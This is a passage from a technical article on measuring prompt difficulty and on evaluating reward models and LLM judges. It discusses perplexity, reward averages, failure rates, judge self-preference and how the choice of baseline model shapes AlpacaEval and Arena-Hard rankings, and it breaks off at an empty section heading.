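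Real ratings show a similar separation. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used 1,600 machine-written news summaries rated by eight people and 17 language models. Separately for the people and the models, the researchers predicted each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect under review, such as coherence. They treated a summary as hard to judge when its actual ratings fell far from the predictions. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.37 for estimated quality but only 0.09 for judging difficulty. With only expert human raters and the larger language models, the figures were 0.69 and 0.09.

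Part of that low correlation may be noise, because each difficulty measure rests on few ratings. Noise is less likely to explain the differences between aspects, which are averaged over all 1,600 summaries. Checking a summary's consistency with its source was hard for the language models in 75 percent of cases and for people in 51 percent. Judging coherence was hard for the models in 35 percent and for people in 57 percent. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) similarly found that, for children's short answers, how well human markers agreed on a question did not reliably predict how well language models would mark it.

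### Perplexity

The cheapest measure needs only a language model and some text. If a text $y$ has $T$ tokens and follows a prompt $x$, its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one in four.

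An evaluator can compute this for the prompt itself, leaving out the condition on $x$, or for a response to the prompt, which measures something different. Prompt perplexity is high for rare languages, specialist vocabulary and spelling mistakes, and it only weakly indicates how hard the task is. For example, "Wat is teh captial of frnace" has high perplexity but is easy to answer. Nobody can answer "Will it rain in Paris a year from today?", even though it is written in ordinary English.

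Response perplexity is closer to the task, but the evaluator has to choose whose responses to score. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of how judge models treat different languages, places each answer after its question, where the judge's own answer would go, and computes the judge's perplexity on the answer alone. High perplexity can mean that the subject is unfamiliar to the model or that the prompt has many good answers, as a request for a story does. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality, because a model can give high probability to a fluent but wrong answer. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of a mathematics problem's difficulty differed substantially from its uncertainty about the next token.

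### The average reward of sampled responses

Another approach is to have a policy answer the prompt several times and average the scores from a reward model:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y_j).$$

A low average reward across responses suggests a hard prompt. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) computed this average for about 61,000 prompts, with ten responses to each, in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. The two policies they compared ranked the prompts fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.68. More than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter for both policies, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. When they changed the reward model instead of the policy, the correlation was 0.72.

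Ten responses may be enough for a rough ranking, but the evidence for this is weak. Xiao and colleagues found that the distribution of averages from ten responses was very close to the distribution from twenty, but the distributions can match even when individual prompts change rank. They also cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05 as support, but a low p-value in that test is evidence that the distributions differ. With this many prompts, even a trivial difference would produce a low p-value. The standard error is a more direct check. If the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, an average of ten has a standard error of about 0.32, which is small only if prompts differ by much more than that.

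Sampling more responses won't remove the arbitrary offset $c(x)$, so a prompt can look hard just because the reward model gives it low scores. Agreement between two reward models makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since both may share a bias, such as the lower scores for longer prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found.

Xiao and colleagues used the measure to choose training data. A policy answers each prompt five times, the reward model picks the best and worst responses, and direct preference optimization trains the policy on that pair. They tested the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts, using win rates adjusted for response length. Training on the hardest quarter of the prompts raised the win rate of Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter policy, from 18.1 to 24.2 percent, while training on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 29.5 percent. Training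 on only the easiest 30 percent of the whole training set gave 38.9 percent, compared with 34.4 percent for the full set.

The average is therefore a useful predictor, but it isn't clear which kind of difficulty is responsible. The policy may have been too weak to learn from those prompts, as Xiao and colleagues believe. Or the prompts may have been hard to judge, so that the reward model chose the wrong pairs. Picking the best of 20 responses instead of five did not help, but the same reward model still picked them. With a stronger policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the disadvantage almost disappeared, with the hardest quarter giving 34.3 percent and the easier prompts 34.8 percent.

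### Failure rates

When prompts have answer keys, an evaluator can count the share of models that fail. For $M$ models, this is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\text{model } m \text{ fails on } x],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The same idea works for repeated attempts by one model, but the result depends on the rule for success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes the expected success rate from pass@K, which counts a question as solved if any of $K$ attempts is correct. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five will solve the question at least once in ten tries 89 percent of the time. The same question is hard by the first measure and easy by the second.

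The choice of models matters just as much. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 models on 35,550 questions. With only models above 50 billion parameters, 58 percent of the questions came out as overly easy. With only small or only medium-sized models, more than 30 percent came out as impossible. Mixing the sizes reduced these extreme cases to under 3 percent. Extreme cases are a problem because a measure can't rank questions that all score at its limit.

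Zhang and colleagues also refined the count, because a failure by a strong model is better evidence of difficulty than a failure by a weak one. They set

$$d_x \propto \sum_{m \text{ fails } x} \frac{a_m}{n_m},$$

where $a_m$ is model $m$'s ability score and $n_m$ is the number of questions it fails. The ability scores depend in turn on the difficulty of the questions each model gets right, so the method updates the two sets of scores alternately until they settle. Item response theory also estimates ability and difficulty together, but with an explicit model of the chance of success.

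To test the result, 20 people chose the harder question in each of 70 pairs. The plain failure count matched their consensus on 62.9 percent of the pairs, and the weighted version matched it on 90 percent. The sample is small, and the 90 percent figure depended on using the mixed pool of models. With models of similar size, agreement was between 38.6 and 64.3 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

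Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so the evaluator has to define failure another way. The evaluator could count a response as a failure if an oracle rates it below a fixed threshold, or if a voter judges both responses bad. A threshold discards information because a response just below it counts the same as a useless one. Counting losses to a baseline model would make the measure depend on the baseline's own strengths and weaknesses.

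### Difficulty ratings from people and language models

An evaluator can also ask a person or a model to rate the prompt's difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rated each task in whole numbers from 1 (very hard) to 10 (very easy), with separate runs for how hard it would be for a typical language model and for a typical college graduate. It makes sense to ask the two questions separately because the answers often differ. Ratings are quick and need no sampled responses, but *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and mainly reflect what people find hard.

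*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that language models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, but human players did about as well as usual. A person rating such questions would have little reason to mark them as hard.

Language models are also unreliable at judging how hard questions are for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared their estimates with real difficulty on medical, English and SAT questions. The estimates clustered at the easy end, and larger models were not reliably better. In *QuantumBench* (2025), by contrast, a GPT-5 model rated physics questions as harder than human experts did, perhaps because long descriptions and equations made simple problems look advanced. Because the errors can go in either direction, subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not correct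 them.

Models can agree on difficulty ratings that are wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* found that models agreed with one another more than with the real difficulty. Xiao and colleagues sorted their reward averages and GPT-4o's difficulty ratings into four levels, and the two matched in more than 85 percent of cases. But both measures come from language models, so a stronger check would use human ratings of the responses.

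Some evidence suggests that models contain more information about difficulty than their ratings show. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained simple predictors on the internal activations of language models. The best predictions correlated at 0.88 with human-based difficulty in competition mathematics, but only at 0.58 with difficulty based on language models' attempts at school mathematics problems. The two sets contain different problems, and labels from model attempts are noisy, so the gap doesn't prove that human difficulty is easier to predict.

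### Why a reward model cannot supply its own difficulty labels

Each of these measures describes a prompt in relation to some model or rater. Perplexity changes with the model that computes it, and failure rates change with the pool. The average reward depends on both the policy and the reward model. A difficulty label from 2024 may therefore be little help in identifying which prompts are hard for current policies.

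This dependence is most serious when the reward model under test also supplies the labels. Suppose the responses to a tax question and a recipe request both have an average true quality of 6, but the reward model gives them averages of 4 and 8. An evaluator who sorts by these scores would label the tax question hard and the recipe request easy. The evaluator might then conclude that the reward model correctly gives lower scores on harder prompts, although both prompts have the same average oracle score.

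The same problem affects larger tests. The prompts with the lowest averages will include many that the reward model scored too low by mistake. Even if its errors average zero over the whole set, the model will seem to underrate responses to "hard" prompts, because its errors helped determine which prompts were labeled hard. Comparisons between two reward models are also harder to interpret, since each model would have its own set of hard prompts. The evaluator should instead sort prompts by oracle ratings of separately sampled responses. Averages from other reward models are easier to obtain, but they help only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

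Letting the reward models choose the test cases can still be useful if an oracle decides who is right. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, tested ten reward models in this way. They put each model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and, for every two models $A$ and $B$, found the response pairs with the largest value of

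$$\big|[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)]\big|.$$

Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response. The reward models agreed with it on 24.9 to 91.6 percent of their disputed pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed least often, though it has the highest score among leading models on the well-known test RewardBench 2.

The ten rates measure how often each reward model was right when it disagreed with another model in the group, so a rate of 24.9 percent does not mean that the model is wrong about three quarters of ordinary pairs. The rates average 49.9 percent because, when two models disagree, normally only one is right. Adding a weak reward model to the group would probably raise the others' rates without making any of them better.

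### Judges on questions they cannot answer

A prompt that is hard to answer is often hard to judge as well, at least when the judge is a language model. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models that solved problems more accurately also judged better, and that all the judges reached about 95 percent accuracy when given the correct answers. But solving a problem didn't guarantee a correct verdict, since judges still chose wrongly on 14.9 to 35.2 percent of the problems they had solved themselves.

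A simple comparison can exaggerate how much worse judges do on questions they can't answer themselves. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked judges to mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score, which penalizes both rejecting correct answers and approving wrong ones, of 88.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7 on the rest. Lin and colleagues trace much of this gap to the mix of answers. The judges approved too many answers, so they scored well when most answers were correct and badly when most were wrong. Other models tend to fail the same questions as the judge, so part of its lower score on those questions comes from applying the same leniency to more wrong answers.

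Difficulty can also make a judge appear to favour its own responses. Earlier studies had judges compare their own response with another model's and measured how strongly they favoured their own when it was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that the judge has already failed on these prompts. A judge that guesses will choose its own bad response half the time, even if it has no preference for itself.

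Their solution is a control comparison. Suppose judge $J$'s response $o_J$ lost to a reference response $o_R$, according to an answer key or a panel of other models. The researchers find a response $o_K$ from a different model that also lost to $o_R$. They then ask the judge about both pairs and compute

$$\Delta = P_J(o_J \text{ beats } o_R) - P_J(o_K \text{ beats } o_R).$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, the judge is just as likely to choose another model's inferior response as its own. On MMLU, another set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5 percent chance of winning, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

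Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control removed 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In half of the experiments, the result was no longer statistically significant, and 44 percent showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own responses. The average is high partly because reductions of more than 100 percent offset smaller ones, and some large preferences remained. For Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, for example, 23.3 of the original 65.4 points remained. Larger models often kept a clear preference for their own responses.

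The matching requires only that the control response and the judge's own response both lost to the reference, so one could still be much worse than the other. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matching, including a version that required both responses to give the same wrong answer, and got consistent but noisier results.

### Judges and predictable text

Judges also tend to favour text that is predictable to them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's responses to 194 prompts, and no judge saw its own responses. Each family still got more support from its own judge than from the other judges, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Responses from the judge's family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for other responses.

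When Awuni and colleagues added this difference in predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61 percent. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs barely changed it, so differences in quality that people could see don't seem to explain the effect. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference. Something else might make a response both easier to predict and more attractive to the judge. Testing this would require an experiment that changes predictability while holding quality fixed.

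If the preference is causal, it will distort difficulty measures that rely on a judge's ratings. Prompts that call for unusual writing, such as experimental poems, will look hard even when policies answer them well.

### Close pairs and the chance rate

The quality gap between responses limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better response 88 percent of the time when the scores differ by 2, but only 55 percent of the time when they differ by 0.2. A reward model with exactly the right scores would match a single human vote at those same rates, so its measured accuracy could fall by 33 points just because the responses were closer in quality, with the same reward model and prompts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a similar drop for language model judges, which were about 96 percent accurate overall but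 only 60 to 70 percent accurate on ambiguous items. With the basic instructions, 359 of the 406 errors were on ambiguous items.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses different methods to produce wrong responses for different kinds of prompt. In five of the test's six domains, the reward model must pick the correct response out of four. The table shows the range of scores among 21 leading models.

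| Domain | What is wrong with the other three responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | They break a rule such as avoiding the letter u | 35.0–66.3% |
| Mathematics | They reach a wrong answer | 61.7–89.8% |
| Factuality | They contain factual errors, some of them deliberately subtle | 67.4–87.2% |
| Focus | They answer a slightly altered prompt | 80.5–98.4% |
| Safety | They comply with requests that call for a refusal | 88.1–96.9% |

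These figures don't show that requests for precise instructions are harder to answer than general questions. A response that breaks one small rule may otherwise be excellent, so the reward model has to detect a single flaw. An off-topic response contains much more evidence of a problem. If Malik and colleagues had used off-topic responses in every domain, the scores might have been high throughout.

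The format of the test also affects accuracy. A reward model that guesses is right 50 percent of the time with two responses and 25 percent with four. One common adjustment is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the chance rate. By this measure, 80 percent with two responses and 70 percent with four both score 0.6.

The adjustment doesn't make the formats fully comparable, because the correct response now has to beat three rivals. If a reward model ranks it above each rival 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it picks the correct response $0.9^3 = 72.9$ percent of the time. The adjusted score falls from 0.8 to 0.64 even though the model is no worse at any single comparison. In practice, one low score for the correct response can lose all three comparisons, so the errors are correlated and the drop will usually be smaller. Models score about 20 points lower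 on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. Some of that drop comes from the format and isn't evidence that the new prompts are harder.

The sixth domain, Ties, uses prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1 meets the first requirement but not the second. The problem would not show up in ordinary accuracy, but a policy trained on those scores would gain more by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

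## Comparing policies against a fixed baseline model

An evaluator can avoid measuring difficulty by comparing every policy with the same baseline model, or anchor. The baseline usually does worse on hard prompts too, so a policy can still win with a weak response. This method also takes far fewer matchups than comparing every pair of policies. With 20 policies and an outside baseline, it takes 20 matchups instead of 190.

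### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard produce a win rate

To score a policy on AlpacaEval, a developer collects its responses to 805 prompts, and a language model judge compares each one with a stored baseline response. The win rate is the average verdict. AlpacaEval originally used Davinci003, an early OpenAI model, as its baseline. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists versions of GPT-4 Turbo as both the later baseline and the default judge. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates come from a regression that includes a term for each prompt's difficulty.

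Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt by how many of seven criteria it met. These criteria are much like those for Arena's Hard category. The researchers discarded prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

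Arena-Hard's judge writes its own answer to the prompt, then rates its preference between the two responses on a five-point scale. It does the rating twice, with the responses swapped, because their order can sway the verdict. This gives 1,000 verdicts per policy, for about $20. With GPT-4-0314 as the baseline, Arena-Hard separated 87.4 percent of the pairs among 20 models, meaning that their confidence intervals did not overlap, compared with 22.6 percent for MT-Bench. The choice of prompts explains some of this difference. When Li and colleagues applied the same selection method to another collection of chat logs, the resulting prompts separated 86.7 percent of model pairs, while 250 random prompts from those logs separated 75.6 percent.

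Arena-Hard turns its verdicts into Bradley–Terry scores, but with a single baseline this can't change the order of the policies. If every comparison involves baseline $b$, and policy $m$ has a win rate of $w_m$ against it, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$r_m - r_b = \log\frac{w_m}{1-w_m}.$$

A win rate of 60 percent puts a policy 0.41 above the baseline, and 75 percent puts it 1.10 above. A higher win rate always means a higher score.

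### What the comparison removes and what it adds

In the notation for the parts of a score, the gap in quality between policy $m$ and the baseline on prompt $x$ is

$$s_{mx}-s_{bx} = (\alpha_m-\alpha_b) + (\gamma_{mx}-\gamma_{bx}) + (\varepsilon_{mx}-\varepsilon_{bx}).$$

Subtracting the baseline's score from the policy's cancels the prompt effect $\beta_x$ but introduces the baseline's strengths and weaknesses on each prompt, $\gamma_{bx}$, and its noise. These terms are the same for every policy, so they would also cancel in a comparison of two policies' average score gaps. A win rate instead counts how often the gap is positive, so the baseline's quality on each prompt sets the threshold a policy must exceed to win.

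The invented policies show how much this can matter. Suppose half the prompts are easy and the judge always picks the better response. The original baseline has a quality of 8 on easy prompts and 4 on hard ones. A new baseline has 9 and 3, so both average 6.

| Policy | Average quality | Win rate against original baseline | Win rate against new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 6.75 | 100% | 50% |
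| C | 6.75 | 75% | 100% |

B and C have the same average quality, and each wins half of their direct comparisons. Yet B leads C by 25 points against the original baseline and trails C by 50 against the new one. B also ties with A against the new baseline, despite being better than A on every prompt. Both A and B lose to that baseline on all the easy prompts and beat it on all the hard ones, so the verdicts contain no evidence that B is better.

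Giving more weight to large wins preserves some information that would otherwise be lost. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an early benchmark that counted a significant win over its baseline, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301, as three wins.

Random variation in the baseline's responses also affects every policy's score. If the baseline's only response to a prompt happens to break off halfway, every policy wins easily on that prompt. Testing more policies won't average this out, but using more prompts will. The evaluator could also collect several baseline responses per prompt, or compare each policy's response with a baseline response of average quality.

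### Results from 22 baselines

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline affects a ranking. They used 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 (500 difficult queries and 250 creative-writing requests). Five language models each judged every pair of responses, for 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in all. They then used each model in turn as the baseline, ranked the models using only the comparisons with it, and computed the Kendall correlation with the ranking from all pairs.

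With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation ranged from 0.818 with o3 as the baseline to 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B. The 22 models make 231 pairs, so these correlations mean that 21 pairs were ordered differently from the full ranking with o3 as the baseline, and five with Gemma. Mid-ranked models generally made the best baselines, and models near the top or bottom made the worst. o3, which DeepSeek-V3 ranked strongest, was the worst baseline for all five judges. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models, the correlation was 0.964 for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.600 for Falcon 40B, a weak model.

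The ranking from all pairs comes from the same judge, so these correlations measure only how closely a single baseline reproduces that ranking, and the judge could still be wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings with Arena's human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the full ranking had a correlation of 0.495 with the human one, and the single-baseline rankings averaged only slightly less, at 0.480. They ranged from 0.324 with o3 as the baseline to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B, although with 22 baselines, one may beat the full ranking by luck. The human ranking provides less evidence against weak baselines, since Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, gave 0.448.

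The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Across the five judges, the full ranking's correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a spread of 0.18. With the judge fixed, changing the baseline changed the correlation by 0.16 to 0.30.

### Informative prompts and the sample size they imply

o3 is a poor baseline because it wins too often. DeepSeek-V3 preferred it to every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When every policy loses on a prompt, that result doesn't help to rank them.

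Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two policies if they get different verdicts against the baseline. A baseline's informativeness is the share of such cases over all $N$ prompts and all pairs of the $M$ policies:

$$I = \frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{x}\sum_{a<b}\mathbf{1}[v_{xa}\neq v_{xb}],$$

where $v_{xa}$ is policy $a$'s verdict on prompt $x$. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

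| Baseline | Informativeness | Correlation with all-pairs ranking | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 45.5% | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3 235B | 57.6% | 0.844 | 0.571 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 61.1% | 0.948 | 0.486 |

Informativeness explained about 59 percent of the variation in how well the baselines reproduced the full ranking. Despite its 500 sweeping wins, o3's informativeness is above one third because the researchers counted narrow and clear losses as different verdicts. An evaluation that records only wins and losses would discard that difference.

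If a consistent judge gives only wins and losses against a baseline, the verdicts can't separate much more than half of the pairs of policies on a prompt. Suppose 10 of 20 policies beat the baseline and 10 lose. The verdicts separate each winner from each loser, which is 100 of the 190 pairs, or 53 percent. If only two policies win, they separate 36 pairs, or 19 percent. A baseline that ranks near the middle of the policies on most prompts comes closest to the maximum.

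Low informativeness means that the evaluator needs more prompts. Suppose policy A does better than B on 55 percent of the prompts that are informative for the two. A sign test, which ignores ties and asks whether the remaining split could be chance, requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 617$$

informative prompts. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total number of prompts is then roughly $n/I$. At 45 percent informativeness, the evaluator needs 617/0.45, or 1,372 prompts, almost twice as many as Arena-Hard v2.0 contains.

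| A's share of the informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total at 61% informative | Total at 45% informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The 55 percent is A's share of the prompts on which the two policies get different verdicts, not its win rate against the baseline. At 45 percent informativeness, A does better than B on about 25 percent of all prompts, B does better on 20 percent, and they tie on the rest. The prompt totals may be too low for similar policies, because they assume the average informativeness over all pairs, and similar policies probably get the same verdict more often than the average pair. A test that also uses the size of each difference needs fewer prompts. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, with average informativeness and a similarly small difference,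 the number fell from 1,143 to 930.

Informativeness is useful for comparing baselines under one judge, and a small trial is enough. With 10 random prompts and at least three policies, the estimates correlated with the figures from the full dataset at above 0.86. Informativeness can't be used to compare judges, because a judge that picked one of five verdicts at random would give two policies different verdicts 80 percent of the time, which is higher than any figure in the study.

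### The best baseline depends on which policies are close

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) used about 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena to test rankings based on a single baseline. They used each of the 10 models with the most votes as a baseline and ranked the other models by their win rates against it. The Kendall correlations between these rankings and the Bradley–Terry ranking from all the votes were between 0.40 and 0.58.

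Noise explains part of this poor agreement, because each baseline had only 3,448 to 7,387 votes, spread over dozens of opponents. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4-1106-preview, AlpacaEval's usual baseline, had the lowest correlation, since that model also had the most votes. It was still the best baseline for ranking the strongest quarter of the models, a group it belongs to. An evaluator who wants to separate leading models therefore needs a baseline from the middle of that group, even if it beats every model outside the group.

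The advantage of a mid-ranked baseline was less clear in an experiment with a language model judge. Xu, Gaur and colleagues ranked 46 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, using 20 different baselines. Baselines from each of the top three quarters gave average correlations of 0.74 to 0.75 with the human ranking, and those from the bottom quarter gave 0.71. For pairs of models less than two points apart in win rate, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.14 whichever quarter the baseline came from, so a better baseline did not make such small differences meaningful.

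### Non-transitive verdicts

Scoring policies against a fixed baseline also means comparing them with each other only indirectly. If the judge prefers policy A to the baseline and the baseline to policy B, the evaluator concludes that A is better than B. This assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that the judge would also prefer A to B in a direct comparison.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval's prompts and 20 models. For each pair of responses, they averaged the judge's preference over both presentation orders and treated an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie. They looked at three models at a time and counted the prompts on which the three pairwise verdicts conflicted. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the verdicts conflicted on 4.0 percent of prompts when the models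 were far apart in ability and 8.5 percent when all three were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they conflicted on 21 to 23 percent in every case.

Many of these conflicts involved ties, as when the judge preferred A to B and B to C but called A and C equal. Without the tie range, GPT-4 Turbo's rates fell to between 0.3 and 2.9 percent. Many conflicts also came from the judge's sensitivity to the order of the responses. For the three close models, 67 of the 68 conflicts were on prompts where swapping the order changed at least one verdict. Asking the judge to reason before choosing made its verdicts less sensitive to order, but more than doubled the conflicts, to 153.

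Counting conflicts misses smaller inconsistencies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A beating C should equal those of A beating B plus those of B beating C. GPT-4 Turbo, as a contestant, won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured the distance between observed and expected preferences on each prompt. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this distance too was greatest for closely matched models.

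The researchers then used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only four models kept the same rank throughout, and on average, two rankings put 61 percent of the models in the same position. Matching exact positions is a demanding standard, since moving one model from fifth to tenth changes the positions of six models. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, reports that changing the baseline shifted the win rates but left the ranking largely stable.

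A ranking can change with the baseline even when the judge is perfectly consistent. In the invented example, the judge always picked the better response, and B and C still changed places. Xu, Ruis and colleagues attribute the changes in rank in their experiment to non-transitive verdicts, but the overall win rates contained no cycles in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. Some of the changes could therefore come from the models' different strengths on different prompts.

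Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that inconsistent verdicts do little harm to a ranking because most occur between items of similar quality. They had six language models compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated, and found no cycles. Most conflicts came from judges that couldn't separate A from B or B from C but preferred A to C, which is reasonable if small differences add up. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict when the two texts were swapped in only 22 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Their rankings were still about equally accurate, correlating with the human ranking at 0.68 and 0.69.

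This is good evidence about rankings that use every pair, where errors have many chances to cancel out, but there are fewer such chances when a policy is compared with only one baseline. Brocai and Becker also accept that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares models of similar ability. Newer judges still produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

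### What comparing all pairs repairs

Xu, Ruis and colleagues address this with a round-robin tournament, in which every policy plays every other and a Bradley–Terry fit combines the results. Scores then no longer depend on a single opponent. If the three invented policies and both baselines all play one another, B and C each average 75 percent and tie, as their equal average quality would suggest. But the result still depends on which models take part. Without A, C would average 75 percent and B only 67.

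In the experiment, the round robin raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.632 to 0.684 without an adjustment for response length, and from 0.821 to 0.863 with one. Among the 190 pairs of models, the number in the wrong order fell from 35 to 30 without the adjustment and from 17 to 13 with it. The length adjustment alone reduced the number of misordered pairs by 18 and required no new comparisons. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore deal with known judge biases before running a round robin.

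The researchers also tested SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer matchups than the full round robin. It compares each new policy first with a random opponent and then, one at a time, with the policies whose current scores are closest to its own. Adding a policy to a leaderboard of 20 takes five matchups instead of 20. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as those from the full round robin.

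### Choosing a design

The table shows how many verdicts each design needs for 20 policies and 750 prompts. Judging both orders doubles every figure.

| Design | Verdicts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 142,500 | Cost grows with the square of the number of policies |
| SWIM tournament | 48,750 | Early scores determine later opponents |
| Three outside baselines | 45,000 | Costs three times as much as one baseline |
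| One outside baseline | 15,000 | The ranking depends on the baseline |

When a developer is deciding whether to replace the current release, that release can serve as the baseline. Comparing the new version with it directly takes 750 verdicts and requires no indirect inference. The result applies only to that pair, so if two candidates win 58 and 56 percent against the current release, the developer should compare them with each other before choosing. AlpacaEval's documentation warns against replacing human judgment with an automatic evaluation when deciding whether to release a model.

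With only two or three policies, using an outside baseline doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Three policies make three pairs, so comparing them directly takes three comparisons, as does comparing each with the baseline. For larger groups, an evaluator who can run all pairs or a SWIM tournament gets a ranking that depends less on any one opponent.

Using several baselines helps mainly when it increases the number of verdicts. WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 prompts, compares each policy with three baselines of different strengths. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that its combined score correlated with the human ranking at 0.900, compared with 0.852 to 0.890 for the separate baselines. But when they spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several baselines, choosing one at random for each prompt, the ranking did not consistently improve.

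If the budget allows only one baseline, the evaluator should choose a mid-performing model among the policies that need to be told apart and check how informative it is on a few prompts. It's also better to avoid a baseline from the judge's model family, because Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that the judge would favour it, which would lower the win rates of policies from other families.

A good baseline can become a bad one as models improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that o3-mini was the most informative of the 22 baselines they tested. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a table of published results, gives it a score of exactly 50, which suggests that it is the benchmark's baseline. But the 16 models on LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* page average 66 percent and the leader scores 86, so o3-mini is no longer in the middle of that group. When an evaluator replaces a baseline,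 the old and new win rates are not comparable, so the evaluator has to compare the older policies against the new baseline too.

Arena also uses "anchoring" to mean fixing one model's score so that leaderboards from different dates share a scale, which does not affect rankings. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes fixing Mixtral's score at 1,114 for this purpose.

### How a bad baseline shows in the data

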